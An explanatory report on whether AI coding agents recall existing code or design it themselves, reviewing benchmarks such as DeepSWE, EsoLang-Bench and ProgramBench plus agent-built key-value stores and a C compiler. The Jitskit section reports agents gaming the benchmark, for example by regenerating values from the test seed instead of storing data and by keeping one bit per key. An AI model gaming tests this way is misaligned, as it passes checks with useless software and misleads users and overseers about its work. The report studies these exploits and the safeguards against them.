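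Date-based splits become harder to use as training cutoffs approach the present. Wu and colleagues assume that an unpublished cutoff falls three months before a model's release, so a model released in October 2026 could have seen programs from as late as July. Three months may be long enough to collect new bug fixes, but few databases or compilers go from a first version to a mature test suite in that time. Coding agents, possibly including the model under test, may have written the ones that do. A new project can also contain old code, as Wu and colleagues found with BenchChecker.

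The new tasks may also end up in the next model's training data, so researchers can't compare successive models on the same set and still rely on the tasks' dates to guard against recall.

### Private changes to public projects

Benchmark makers can also write new tasks themselves instead of waiting for new programs. Huang and colleagues described one such benchmark, DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, in July 2026. It has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages, according to the research group Epoch AI. The makers wrote every task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the solutions should not be in any model's training data. Handwritten tests accept any implementation with the required behavior. The agents have no internet access.

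The claim that the tasks are new therefore depends on who wrote them and where the solutions went. Someone could still have made the same change in their own copy of a project, or a very similar change in a different project.

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an example from ABS, a small programming language. ABS can already select part of a list or text by its start and end. The agent has to add a third number, the step, so that `"abcdef"[0:6:2]` takes every second letter and returns `"ace"`. Python has used this notation for decades, even if the change is new to ABS. A model can therefore recall what the feature should do, and may also recall how other interpreters implement it. It can't recall how to fit the feature into ABS's own code, so the task tests that part best.

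In early DeepSWE results, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 70%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 58%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 5%. By early October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, who collected those October scores, took more precautions with their own benchmark in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). Its 100 tasks come from engineers who know the projects well. A typical request has 148 words, while a typical reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to make many decisions itself. The engineers were not allowed to use any bug that someone had already fixed in public. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with 499,647 others from 93 public benchmark datasets, and a language model that reviewed the closest pairs found no duplicates. The comparison did not cover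 ordinary repositories, where most code is. They keep 76 of the tasks private and watch the original projects for later changes that overlap with the solutions.

These are the scores of five of the seven models they tested:

| Model | Average score with partial credit | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
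| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |

The last column is the closer comparison with DeepSWE, because DeepSWE gives no partial credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed more than 71% of their DeepSWE attempts but earned full credit in fewer than 4% of their runs here. Task selection partly explains the low scores, since Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because current models found them hard. The two benchmarks also give agents different tools and grade them differently. For these reasons, the gap alone does not show that the models relied on memory on DeepSWE.

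Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the projects themselves are public and probably in the models' training data. One task changes SQLAlchemy, a widely used Python library for working with databases. An agent may have memorized its files and class names, and Chen and colleagues found that such familiarity saves an agent a lot of searching. These tasks show whether an agent can extend a familiar program in a new way, but they provide less evidence about whether it could have designed the program.

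### Textbook problems in rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), released in March, tests models on familiar problems in unfamiliar programming languages. Models have to solve 80 short problems, such as adding two integers, sorting numbers or finding prime factors, in five esoteric languages that programmers invented as experiments or jokes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of numbered cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid, Unlambda has functions but no variables, and Shakespeare programs read like plays.

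GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 9 of the 80 problems (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter. The models had the language's documentation and, in some trials, up to five rounds of feedback from running their code, but they had no tools.

The drop from 100% to 11.2% reflects both the models' lack of practice and the difficulty of the languages. Models have seen little Brainfuck, but it is also hard for anyone to write. A Python program can add two numbers in one line, while a Brainfuck program has to read them one character at a time, assemble each number from its digits, keep track of minus signs, add within cells that hold only small numbers, and turn the result back into digits, all without named variables. A model could make mistakes in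 these steps even if it reasoned well about the problem. The 100% doesn't measure reasoning alone either, because models have seen these textbook problems solved in Python many times.

Befunge-98 had the best score even though it is rarer than Whitespace, in which no model solved any problems. If missing practice explained most of the drop, the rarest languages should have the lowest scores. Sharma and Chopra measured rarity by counting the GitHub repositories tagged with each language, and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98. But when they argue that models make different kinds of errors in rarer languages, they contradict these counts by grouping Befunge-98 with the more common languages and Whitespace with the rarer ones.

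Sharma and Chopra also argue that difficulty alone can't explain the drop, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and discovered new algorithms. But those systems worked in familiar notations, so their success isn't evidence of how hard it is to write Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra accept that their evidence doesn't establish the cause. To establish it, they propose inventing a small language as complex as a familiar one and varying how much of it appears in models' training data, an experiment that only someone who trains models could run.

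### The same problems with tools

Newer results have superseded the March figures. In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six models the same 80 problems in four of the languages, but let them work as agents that could edit files, run programs without limit, and submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests.

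| Language | Tagged GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4 without tools (best result) | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. The same model had failed every Whitespace problem without tools, so an inability to solve the problems can't explain that earlier score.

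An interpreter alone did not close the gap. In March, the EsoLang-Bench website listed a best Brainfuck score of 13.8% for an agent that could run its code. In June, GPT-5.4 mini solved only 6.3% of the Brainfuck problems with the same tools as the larger GPT-5.4.

The strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 by avoiding writing the unfamiliar language directly, often using a Python program to generate the code. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote 1,884 characters by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell, write the arithmetic once and reuse it in later problems.

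Sharma and colleagues then prohibited generators. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Writing the generators in Python rather than another language made little difference for GPT-5.4, which solved 77 problems with JavaScript generators and 79 with Rust generators.

They also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when given a written description of it, but solved 64 when given a library of working helper code that contained no solutions to the problems. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. So Sonnet 4.6 mainly lacked the helper code to carry out the strategy, rather than the idea itself. The strongest agents had built that code for themselves during the run.

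The training data is unlikely to have contained finished Brainfuck programs for most of the 80 problems, especially programs tens of thousands of characters long. The results are therefore good evidence that the agents synthesized the text of the programs, but much weaker evidence that they synthesized the logic, because they already knew the algorithms. Generating awkward code from a convenient language is also what compilers do, and some published compilers produce Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the models, because they can't inspect the training data.

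Models with similar scores on a familiar benchmark also scored very differently on the unfamiliar languages. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 76.8% and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, but they averaged 11.3% and 99.7% on the four languages. We would expect this gap if recall raised Kimi K2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified. But the gap could also arise because building a code generator takes skills that fixing a bug doesn't, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 76.8% came from recall.

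### One altered rule in a key-value store

The esoteric-language problems are short. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a larger task, in which agents have up to 20 hours to reimplement the version-control program git in the language Zig. This task is closer in scale to building a database or compiler, but git's code and design have been public for two decades, so an agent can recall both.

Researchers can make such a system partly new by altering its rules. Take a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under each name. A user might enter these commands:

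```
set color red
set color blue
delete color
get color
```

In an ordinary store, the last command finds nothing because `delete` has removed the entry. If the altered specification says that `delete` undoes the most recent `set`, the last command must return `red` instead.

This rule affects much more than one command. An ordinary store can discard `red` as soon as `blue` replaces it, but the altered store has to keep every earlier value, even after a restart. Many stores run a cleanup routine that deletes old values to save disk space, which here would destroy data users may still need. An agent that starts from the familiar design has to rethink how the store keeps its data.

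To separate lost familiarity from added difficulty, researchers can compare a model that knows existing stores very well with one that knows them less well. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | Ordinary store | Altered store | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Less exposed | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

If the altered rule is equally hard for both models, it accounts for 5 points of each drop. The other 15 points of the exposed model's drop are then due to lost familiarity:

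(80 − 60) − (50 − 45) = 15

The result depends on what "equally hard" means. The calculation assumes that the rule lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. The less exposed model lost a tenth of its score. If the added difficulty also lowered the exposed model's score by a tenth, difficulty would account for 8 points of the drop and familiarity for 12. If the rule instead reduces both models' odds of success by the same factor, difficulty accounts for about 3 points and familiarity for about 17.

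The assumption may also be wrong. The 15-point estimate would be too low if a more exposed model is also more capable in general and copes better with any new rule. It would be too high if a weaker model passes only on runs where it keeps the store very simple and the rule is easy to add. Key-value stores are also so common that every current model has some familiarity with them, so even the 5-point drop may include some lost familiarity.

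Chance could also account for the 15 points. If each of the four percentages came from 100 runs, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to +34. Researchers would need roughly 150 runs per percentage to exclude zero.

Examining how the programs fail can reveal more. If the exposed model's store returns nothing after `delete`, the model has followed the ordinary rule instead of its instructions. If the store returns `red` at first but loses that value after the cleanup routine runs, the model applied the specified rule but kept a storage design that doesn't suit it. Both failures suggest reliance on the familiar design. A crash in newly written code instead suggests added difficulty.

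### Writing a new specification

The first step is to search for programs that already do what the specification asks, by behavior as well as by name. For example, a store whose `delete` undoes the last write might exist as version history or rollback, and databases that keep old values are common. No search can prove that a program doesn't exist, so task writers should record where they looked and which existing program came closest.

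The closest existing program can also help benchmark designers choose the specification's rules. They can run the hidden tests on it to see how many it passes. If an ordinary key-value store passes 70% of them, an agent can reach 70% by recalling one, and a score of 75% is poor evidence of design. The designers should then add rules that conflict with the familiar design until the existing program fails most of the tests, or separately report the agent's score on the tests that program fails. The rules should affect how the program stores or processes data, because a rule that only changes the wording of a message mainly tests whether the agent read the specification carefully.

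The new rules also need to make sense together, because if they are arbitrary or contradict each other, failures will mostly reflect confusion. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models could follow the rules of invented libraries almost perfectly once they had the source files, so unfamiliar rules are not a problem in themselves.

The next step is to write the tests from the specification alone. With no original program to supply the expected answers, the test writers have to work them out by hand. This keeps an original's bugs out of the tests, but the test writers can make mistakes of their own. A good safeguard is to have two engineers independently build the program from the specification. Where their programs behave differently, either one of the engineers has made a mistake or the specification leaves a choice open. The two programs would also show how much overlap to expect between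 independent versions, a baseline that E2E-SWE lacks.

Vrdoljak and colleagues check their tests in a similar way. The reference solution must score 100% and the unchanged project 0%. For 35 tasks, they also wrote a different correct solution, which the tests must accept. For 30 tasks, they wrote a solution that cheats, for example by recognizing the test inputs, and the tests must reject it.

Finally, the task has to stay private, because a published specification can soon have public solutions. Sharma and Chopra published their 80 problems together with the test cases, so later models may have seen both. They planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. But outsiders can't check tasks they never see, and Vrdoljak and colleagues compromise by publishing 24 of their 100. Even a private task reaches the developer of a commercial model each time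 an agent using that model attempts it, so keeping it private requires either an agreement that the developer won't train on it or a model that evaluators can run on their own machines.

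## What do the structure and speed of agent-built systems say about where the design came from?

Most large systems that agents have built are of familiar kinds, such as databases and compilers, and the people who commission them seldom test whether the agent recalled an existing implementation. Outsiders often have only the finished system, so they look at its speed and how its code is organized. Either can show that the agent didn't copy a particular older system as a whole, but both are much weaker evidence about whether it remembered the techniques it used.

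### Key-value stores built for a single workload

Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, present Jitskit, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, in which coding agents write key-value stores. An ordinary store has to suit many users, so it contains code that any one of them may never need. Jitskit produces a new store for one situation, which people describe on three cards:

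- The environment card gives the hardware and the memory limit, for example 64 virtual processors and 8 GB.
- The workload card describes the expected traffic, for example 250 million keys, values of 100 bytes, and equal numbers of reads and writes.
- The requirement card lists the commands the store must support and the rules it must keep, such as returning the last value written.

The agents then work in rounds:

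1. A planner proposes a design.
2. A coder writes the complete store in C++.
3. Tests check that the store returns the right data. If it does, a benchmark measures its speed and records details such as how often the data was already in memory.
4. A critic works out which design choices explain the results and advises the planner.

An auditor also periodically reads the code, looks for cheating and writes new tests. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.7 and are not allowed to use existing key-value libraries. Each store gets 50 rounds, at a median cost of $63.

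Liu and colleagues compared Jitskit's stores with four existing ones: FASTER, its successor F2, RocksDB and Redis. Jitskit's were faster on all 18 specifications.

| Workload | Specifications | Speed compared with | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark with three memory limits | 6 | FASTER | up to 2.3 times |
| Reads spread evenly or concentrated on a few keys | 3 | The better of FASTER and F2 | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
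| Time series | 2 | The better of FASTER and F2 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| Mixed or large values | 2 | The better of FASTER and F2 | up to 1.33 times |
| 95% writes | 2 | The better of FASTER and F2 | 2.2 to 4.6 times |
| Recorded traffic from Meta, Tencent and Twitter | 3 | FASTER | 1.07 to 1.40 times |

RocksDB and Redis took part only in the six standard workloads, so most of the 18 wins are over FASTER and F2.

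### What an advantage in speed rules out

A store copied whole from FASTER would run at about the same speed, so one that is 4.6 times as fast must differ from FASTER in some important way. Changing FASTER's settings doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap. When Liu and colleagues tried a range of settings on one workload, FASTER gained at most 14%, and Jitskit's stores were still 1.13 to 2.25 times as fast as the best version of each existing store they tuned. But they tried only some of the possible settings.

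The same argument doesn't cover stores that were not in the comparison, such as Masstree and Memcached. It also doesn't rule out a copy with parts removed. FASTER has code for deleting records and for reusing memory safely while other threads are reading. An agent could recall FASTER's design, leave out whatever the workload never uses, and produce a faster store whose design still comes mostly from FASTER.

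Jitskit's stores leave a lot out. None frees the space that old data occupies, because space doesn't run out during the 30-second benchmark. FASTER frees it continuously. Several stores stop with an error when they reach a fixed size, and one silently overwrites old keys. Some of the speed advantage may come from doing less work. These gaps also suggest that the agents fitted the stores to the tests, since a faithful copy of a mature store would have included the missing parts.

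A speed advantage can also be a measurement error. During development, one apparent 85% gain arose because the test program truncated long values at 64 KB for the new store but at 4 KB for the existing one, so the two stores handled different amounts of data.

### Where the parts came from

With 8 GB of memory and equal numbers of reads and writes, most of the data doesn't fit in memory, so the store has to drop some records. FASTER drops the oldest first, even if users still read them often. Jitskit's store uses CLOCK, a standard method that keeps a record if someone has used it recently. Liu and colleagues attribute the store's 2.3x advantage on this workload to that difference. For a write-only workload, the agents went back to dropping the oldest records, as FASTER does. With 16 GB and only writes, they added W-TinyLFU, a method published in 2017 that stops rarely used records from displacing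 popular ones.

An agent could have recalled each of these methods from papers or public code. Liu and colleagues credit most of the gains to known techniques that Jitskit selects and combines differently for each workload. The selection of techniques for a given workload could still be new.

The paper lists nine design ideas in the store built for Meta's traffic and classifies three as common and six as uncommon. In one of the uncommon ideas, a record's position in the memory buffer also gives its position on disk, so the store needs no table to translate between them. The classification is the researchers' own judgment against FASTER, F2 and the research literature, and the paper doesn't describe a search of public code. An idea that seldom appears in papers may still appear in a repository in the model's training data.

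In another case, the agents may have combined recall with design. In round 20, they enlarged the store's memory buffers, and its speed collapsed. The critic traced this to data waiting to be written to disk, which the operating system was counting against the memory limit. By round 23, the agents had added two system calls, one that sends the data to disk and one that releases the memory. RocksDB and PostgreSQL already use this pair of calls, so the agents may well have remembered it. But they added it to fix a problem they had measured in their own store, and used it for a purpose that Liu and colleagues consider new.

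An experiment with less feedback gives further evidence. In one version, the agents saw only the store's overall speed, without details such as how often the data was in memory or how long threads waited for each other. The table gives speeds in millions of operations per second:

| Memory limit | FASTER | Jitskit, overall speed only | Jitskit, all measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 0.93 | 0.57 | 2.14 |
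| 16 GB | 1.23 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

Without the details, the agents settled on a design much like FASTER's, but it ran slower than FASTER. Both versions used the same model, so the agents could recall the same designs in each. They plausibly started from a design they recalled and moved away from it when measurements justified it. The requirement card could also explain the resemblance, because its crash-recovery rule comes from FASTER, and a store that must follow that rule may end up with a similar design.

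None of this is a test for recall, and the paper doesn't include one. Liu and colleagues did not compare the stores' code with existing code or check what Claude Opus 4.7 remembered of FASTER or RocksDB. They also don't mention cutting off the agents' internet access, so we can't rule out that the agents looked up existing code. A text comparison would be easy to run, at least against RocksDB, which is also written in C++.

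### Original designs that don't do the job

Some of the agents' ideas almost certainly did not come from an existing store, because a store that used them would be useless outside the benchmark. In one run, speed jumped about sixfold after some 12 rounds without progress. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The agent had noticed that the benchmark calculates each value from its key and a short seed, so its store kept only 16 bytes per key and recalculated the value on each read. The store passed the tests because its answers were correct, but it would have lost any real user's data.

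Another exploit involved the keys in Meta's recorded traffic, which the test program had converted to consecutive whole numbers. A key-value store normally uses a hash function, which turns any key into a position in a table, and it needs a way to handle two keys that land on the same position. The agent skipped both steps and used the key's own last binary digits as the position:

```
position = key & (N - 1)
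```

If N is 8, keys 0 to 7 each get their own position. But key 11 gets the same position as key 3, and the store couldn't keep them apart. The store worked on the recorded traffic because no two keys in it shared a position.

By the usual standard, these are good examples of synthesis. In each case, the agent examined its situation and worked out a solution that existing stores don't use. But the solutions addressed the wrong problem, and a user would have been better off with a memorized copy of FASTER. The fact that an agent designed a program itself is therefore no evidence that the program is correct.

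The auditor responds to such exploits by changing what the tests measure. To block the shortcut with the keys, it added a test that reruns the suite with keys scrambled by a rule the agent can't see. The shortcut failed, and the agent had to add a real hash function, which reduced the store's speed by 17%. To stop stores from recalculating values, the benchmark now mixes a random tag into the values on each run, so a store can return them only if it has kept them. Added tests stay in place for later rounds, so the agents can't use the same tricks again. Because the auditor writes its tests during the run, a model can't have memorized them from training data.

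Liu and colleagues point out that using keys directly as positions is legitimate if a user's keys are consecutive numbers, in which case the workload card should include this fact. The same line of code can be a cheat or a sensible optimization, depending on what the specification guarantees.

When reading the code, the auditor missed two of the nine exploits that Liu and colleagues list. In one, a reader could receive half-overwritten data if the new value was the same length as the old one. This happened 3 times in 675 million reads, and ten audits missed it before a large-scale test caught it. In the other, the store kept one bit per key and no data, and ran about 37 times as fast as before. One of the finished stores still drops new data when it can't find a free position within 64 steps, with a comment in the code that this should be extremely rare.

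### Short programs with a few long functions

The structure of the code is another clue to where the design came from. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Yang and colleagues compared the originals with the agents' programs that passed at least 75% of the tests. This left 207 of the 1,800 runs, covering 88 of the 200 tasks.

| Median | Original | Agent's program |
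|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Levels of folders | 2 | 1 |

The agents' programs were shorter than the originals in 85% of these runs. They also had far fewer functions, which were somewhat longer on average:

| Model | Functions in original | Functions in agent's program | Average lines in original | Average lines in agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
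| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 | 26 |

The figures for the originals differ because each model succeeded on different tasks. The models also tended to succeed on smaller programs. The median original here has 3,068 lines, against 8,635 in the whole benchmark, so the comparison provides little evidence about large systems.

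A 1,173-line program can contain at most 38% of the lines in a 3,068-line original. The differences therefore rule out wholesale copying of the original and its layout. The agent could still have recited the parts it did write, since a short program can consist entirely of lines from a longer one.

The choice of language also affects these comparisons. Agents kept the original's language in half of all runs. The share was 70% for programs written in Go, 44% for Rust, and 46% for C and C++. An agent that switches from Rust to Python will usually write fewer lines even if it follows the original's logic closely. It can also merge several remembered functions into one long function, which changes every structural measure in the two tables but not the method.

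The layout of the programs in ProgramBench may simply reflect how agents usually write code. One could test this by giving the same models specifications for which no program exists. If they again wrote three files with a few long functions, the layout would be a habit and not evidence for or against recall.

### What ProgramBench's low scores show about memory

ProgramBench's initial score of zero doesn't rule out that models remembered the programs very well. Press (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, argues that models can't have memorized the answers to benchmarks like it, because their scores are close to zero when a benchmark first appears. But ProgramBench's score counts only full solutions, which have to pass every test, and the median task has 770 tests. If the tests were independent, an agent that remembered a program well enough to pass each one 99% of the time would pass all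 770 only about once in 2,300 attempts.

The partial scores support Press's view better. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each test would almost always pass at least 95% of them, but the best model reached that level on only 3% of the tasks. Even so, the models could have recalled the general design and many individual algorithms.

When ProgramBench launched in May 2026, none of the tested models had completely solved a task. GPT-5.5 became the first to do so a week later, according to Snorkel AI, which interviewed the benchmark's lead author, John Yang. Press's argument doesn't apply to later scores, because an increase can come from better engineering, better recall or both. The structural comparison also covers only the nine original models, and newer ones may organize their programs differently.

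### A C compiler written without internet access

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes the largest of these cases. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

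Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access at any point. This use of the term is looser than the one in the dispute over chardet, since Claude had very probably seen GCC, the best-known open-source C compiler, in training.

The agents did have GCC as a working program. At first all 16 got stuck on the same bugs in the Linux kernel, so Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the selected files, and the test narrowed the selection until it found the faulty one. This showed the agents where their compiler went wrong but not how GCC works, so it isn't evidence that they copied GCC's code. The finished compiler still relies on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, and the demonstration used GCC's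 assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program that can run.

Part of the design came from Carlini rather than from Claude's choices or memory. He required an internal format called SSA, in which each variable is assigned a value only once, because it makes optimization easier. He left the details to the agents.

Unlike Jitskit's fast stores, the compiler produces slow code, but this too is evidence against a faithful copy. Even with all optimizations on, its compiled programs are less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off. An accurate reproduction of GCC's optimizer should have done much better. But a rough reconstruction from memory could easily perform this badly, so the poor speed doesn't show that Claude designed the optimizer itself.

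Carlini gave the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. These models had very probably seen GCC in training too, so exposure alone was not enough. Opus 4.6 may have been better at finding and fixing bugs, but it may also have remembered more.

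The number of files in a program is weak evidence of whether a model recalled its design from memory. The compiler has 351 files in 32 folders, each folder with its own design document. In ProgramBench, where Opus 4.6 was one of the nine models, most successful programs had between one and three files. Much of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because sixteen agents working at once need separate files, and Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticize the design.

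### Comparisons with existing compilers

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that the design came from older compilers. Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, read the code and its history and found that the first major commit already laid out the basic architecture, which follows the classic sequence of compiler steps. He writes "I see nothing novel in this implementation" and concludes that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust.

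Lattner's best evidence is the compiler's vocabulary. The compiler's internal format has an instruction called `GetElementPtr`, LLVM's name for calculating the address of an item inside a larger structure. The compiler also has a step called `Mem2Reg`, LLVM's name for moving variables out of memory. The C language doesn't require either name, and a programmer who didn't know LLVM would be unlikely to choose both. The names show that Claude drew on LLVM's design, but they are weaker evidence that it translated LLVM's code, because they also appear in manuals, courses and other compilers, and Lattner doesn't publish a passage-by-passage comparison.

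The classic sequence of steps in a compiler is poor evidence of copying. Waldek Hebisch (2026) notes on the newsgroup comp.compilers that there are only a few sensible ways to organize a compiler at the top level. He finds that the part of the first version that splits source code into tokens could have come from a textbook, but many human programmers would also start that way.

In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), Derek Jones, who has written several commercial compilers, says the code was so well organized that he immediately suspected Claude had pieced it together from existing compilers. He searched for a selection of its comments and found no matches. This makes it less likely that Claude copied comments on a large scale, but Jones checked only a sample, and a model that translated C code into Rust could easily reword the comments. Replying to Jones,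 Hebisch adds that mechanical changes, such as renaming variables, could also hide borrowed code.

Jones also noticed that the compiler contains code for a standard optimization, calculating a repeated expression only once, but did not perform it in a few tests. A designer who had added this step to meet a need would probably have noticed that it wasn't working, but an agent that included it because compilers usually have one might not. The compiler also accepts many invalid programs that GCC would reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole structures. Jones attributes this to the training data, which consists mostly of valid code. The tests may be equally responsible, because a compiler can build Linux without ever being given an invalid program.

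One commenter on Hacker News claims that the agents' working directory held the source code of several small C compilers, including chibicc, as material for testing. If so, an agent could have looked up another compiler's code without going online. Nobody in the discussion shows that this happened, but the session logs that Carlini's script saved might show whether any agent did.

The same commenter reports that Claude's compiler behaves like chibicc in about 30 unusual cases. If other small compilers behave differently in those cases, the similarities could be evidence that some of the logic came from chibicc. We still wouldn't know whether the agents had remembered its code or read it during the run.

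Another commenter argues that direct translation is unlikely because almost all earlier C compilers are written in C, and Rust's strict rules for managing memory force a different structure. This is a good argument against line-by-line copying but a weaker one against a recalled design, since the Rust code contains LLVM names.

No one appears to have published a systematic comparison between Claude's compiler and older ones. Comparing the text of the main code would be uninformative because the compilers are written in different languages, but the standard C header files are in C, and Lattner mentions reports that some closely resemble existing ones. The C standard fixes much of what such files contain, so researchers would need independently written headers as a control. For the 30 unusual cases, they could run the same inputs through GCC and several small compilers and count how many agree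 with chibicc.
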